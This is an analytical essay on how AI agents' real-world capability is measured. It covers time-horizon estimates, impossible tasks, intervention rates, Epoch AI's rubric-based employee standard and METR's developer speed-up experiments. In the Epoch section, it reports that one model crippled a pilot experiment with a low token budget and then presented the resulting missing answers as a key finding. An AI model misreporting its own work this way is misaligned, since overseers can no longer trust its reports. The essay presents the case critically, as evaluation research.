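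Impossible requests lower the internal horizon for a different reason. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. Like broken benchmark tasks, such requests limit the success rate of even a perfect agent. The next table shows how OpenAI's October horizons would change if some share of the tasks in both bands were impossible and the analyst removed them.

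| Impossible tasks | Success on the rest, 2–4 hours | Success on the rest, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 54% | 41% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, removing them doubles the 80% horizon, which would halve Naam's ratio. If 30% are impossible, removing them would cut the ratio to about 7. Someone comparing the ability of two models should remove impossible tasks, because no model could have done them. But a manager who wants to know how often a delegated job will be finished should leave them in, because real work includes bad requests, as Naam's wider argument about messiness implies.

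The same reasoning applies to the mix of tasks. METR's suite contains self-contained jobs with clear instructions, while OpenAI's records contain whatever its researchers chose to delegate. Naam intends this contrast, but it means his ratio reflects the difference between the two sets of tasks as well as the error in a forecast. The measured gap may even be too small, since researchers presumably keep back some of the work that agents would fail.

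Success means different things in the two sources as well. If a person corrects an agent after ten minutes, the task does not count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have noticed the error by itself. OpenAI reported in September that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean more than 70% of these tasks succeeded with or without help. This may be how OpenAI can say it has built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

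Benchmarks, by contrast, can overstate what agents can do. Maintainers who reviewed AI changes for METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A stricter definition of success would shorten the time horizons measured on benchmarks and close some of the gap between benchmark results and evidence from real work.

Success rates by task length from Anthropic might change these conclusions, but the company has not published them. It reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance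 probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

None of this evidence measures a time horizon. Anthropic could be far ahead on autonomous work, or its researchers could be getting more out of similar agents. Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the assessment.

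Modest corrections greatly reduce Naam's ratio of 33. It falls to about 3 if 15% of tasks were impossible and METR's contractors would have needed five times as long as OpenAI's researchers, and to 1.4 if 30% were impossible instead. Nobody has measured either number at OpenAI, so the data can't establish that METR's charts are wrong by a factor of 33, or even that they are wrong. Naam's practical warning is better supported. An OpenAI researcher who delegated a two-to-four-hour job in October had to expect the agent to need help or fail more than half the time, while a benchmark horizon of many hours would have led the researcher to expect much better results.

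### Epoch AI's employee standard

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by hand, using a rubric for each task that listed what Epoch would expect from an employee. If an agent met every item, Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

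The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be passing the easier items. On every task, the work would have been sent back for changes if a person had submitted it.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would probably have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

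The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on ECI. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ a good deal on real work. The result also slightly supports the idea that Anthropic is ahead, but a 17-point lead on one organisation's rubrics can't be converted into hours.

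A standard that requires an agent to meet every item in a rubric is hard to reach. If a rubric had ten independent items and an agent met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real items are not independent, and some failures are easy for a person to fix. Hong also found that two Claude models worked at the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so an agent's work can have value even when it falls short of an employee's.

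Epoch's choice of tasks makes the headline result look slightly worse for AI than it is. Before the October report, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, "none met the standard" will stay true of the remaining tasks for a long time, even as agents take over more of the job. It would help if Epoch published the number of removed tasks next to the scores.

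### Faster people and finished tasks

An agent can save Epoch's staff time even if it fails Epoch's standard, and passing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that an agent saves any time. METR has tried to measure time savings directly with randomised experiments on software developers. In 2025 it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. That result applies to early-2025 models and is now mainly of historical interest.

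METR repeated the experiment with newer models and found a likely speed-up, but it no longer trusts the method. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and not affect the others. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but if the developer holds back the five tasks it speeds up, METR will find that it saves nothing.

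Time per task can also be a misleading measure when developers run several agents at once. A developer who would need two hours for each of three tasks alone might finish all three in three hours by working on them with agents at the same time. Each task would take 50% longer from start to finish, so a study that compares time per task would report a slowdown, even though the developer got twice as much done in the same time.

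Even a perfect measurement of time saved would not give the rate at which agents finish work alone. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person spends *d* hours on writing instructions and checking the result. If the person has to start again whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is

*d* + (1 − *p*)*h*

At OpenAI's 46% autonomous success rate, a three-hour task takes an expected 2.1 hours if instructions and checking take half an hour, a saving of 29%. If they take an hour and a half, the expected time rises to 3.1 hours at the same success rate, and the person would have been slightly better off without the agent.

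The formula leaves out the value of unfinished work, which can be large. An agent that never completes a task alone has a *p* of zero and would score zero on OpenAI's unaided success rate. But if its drafts reliably cut the remaining work from three hours to one, it makes its user much faster.
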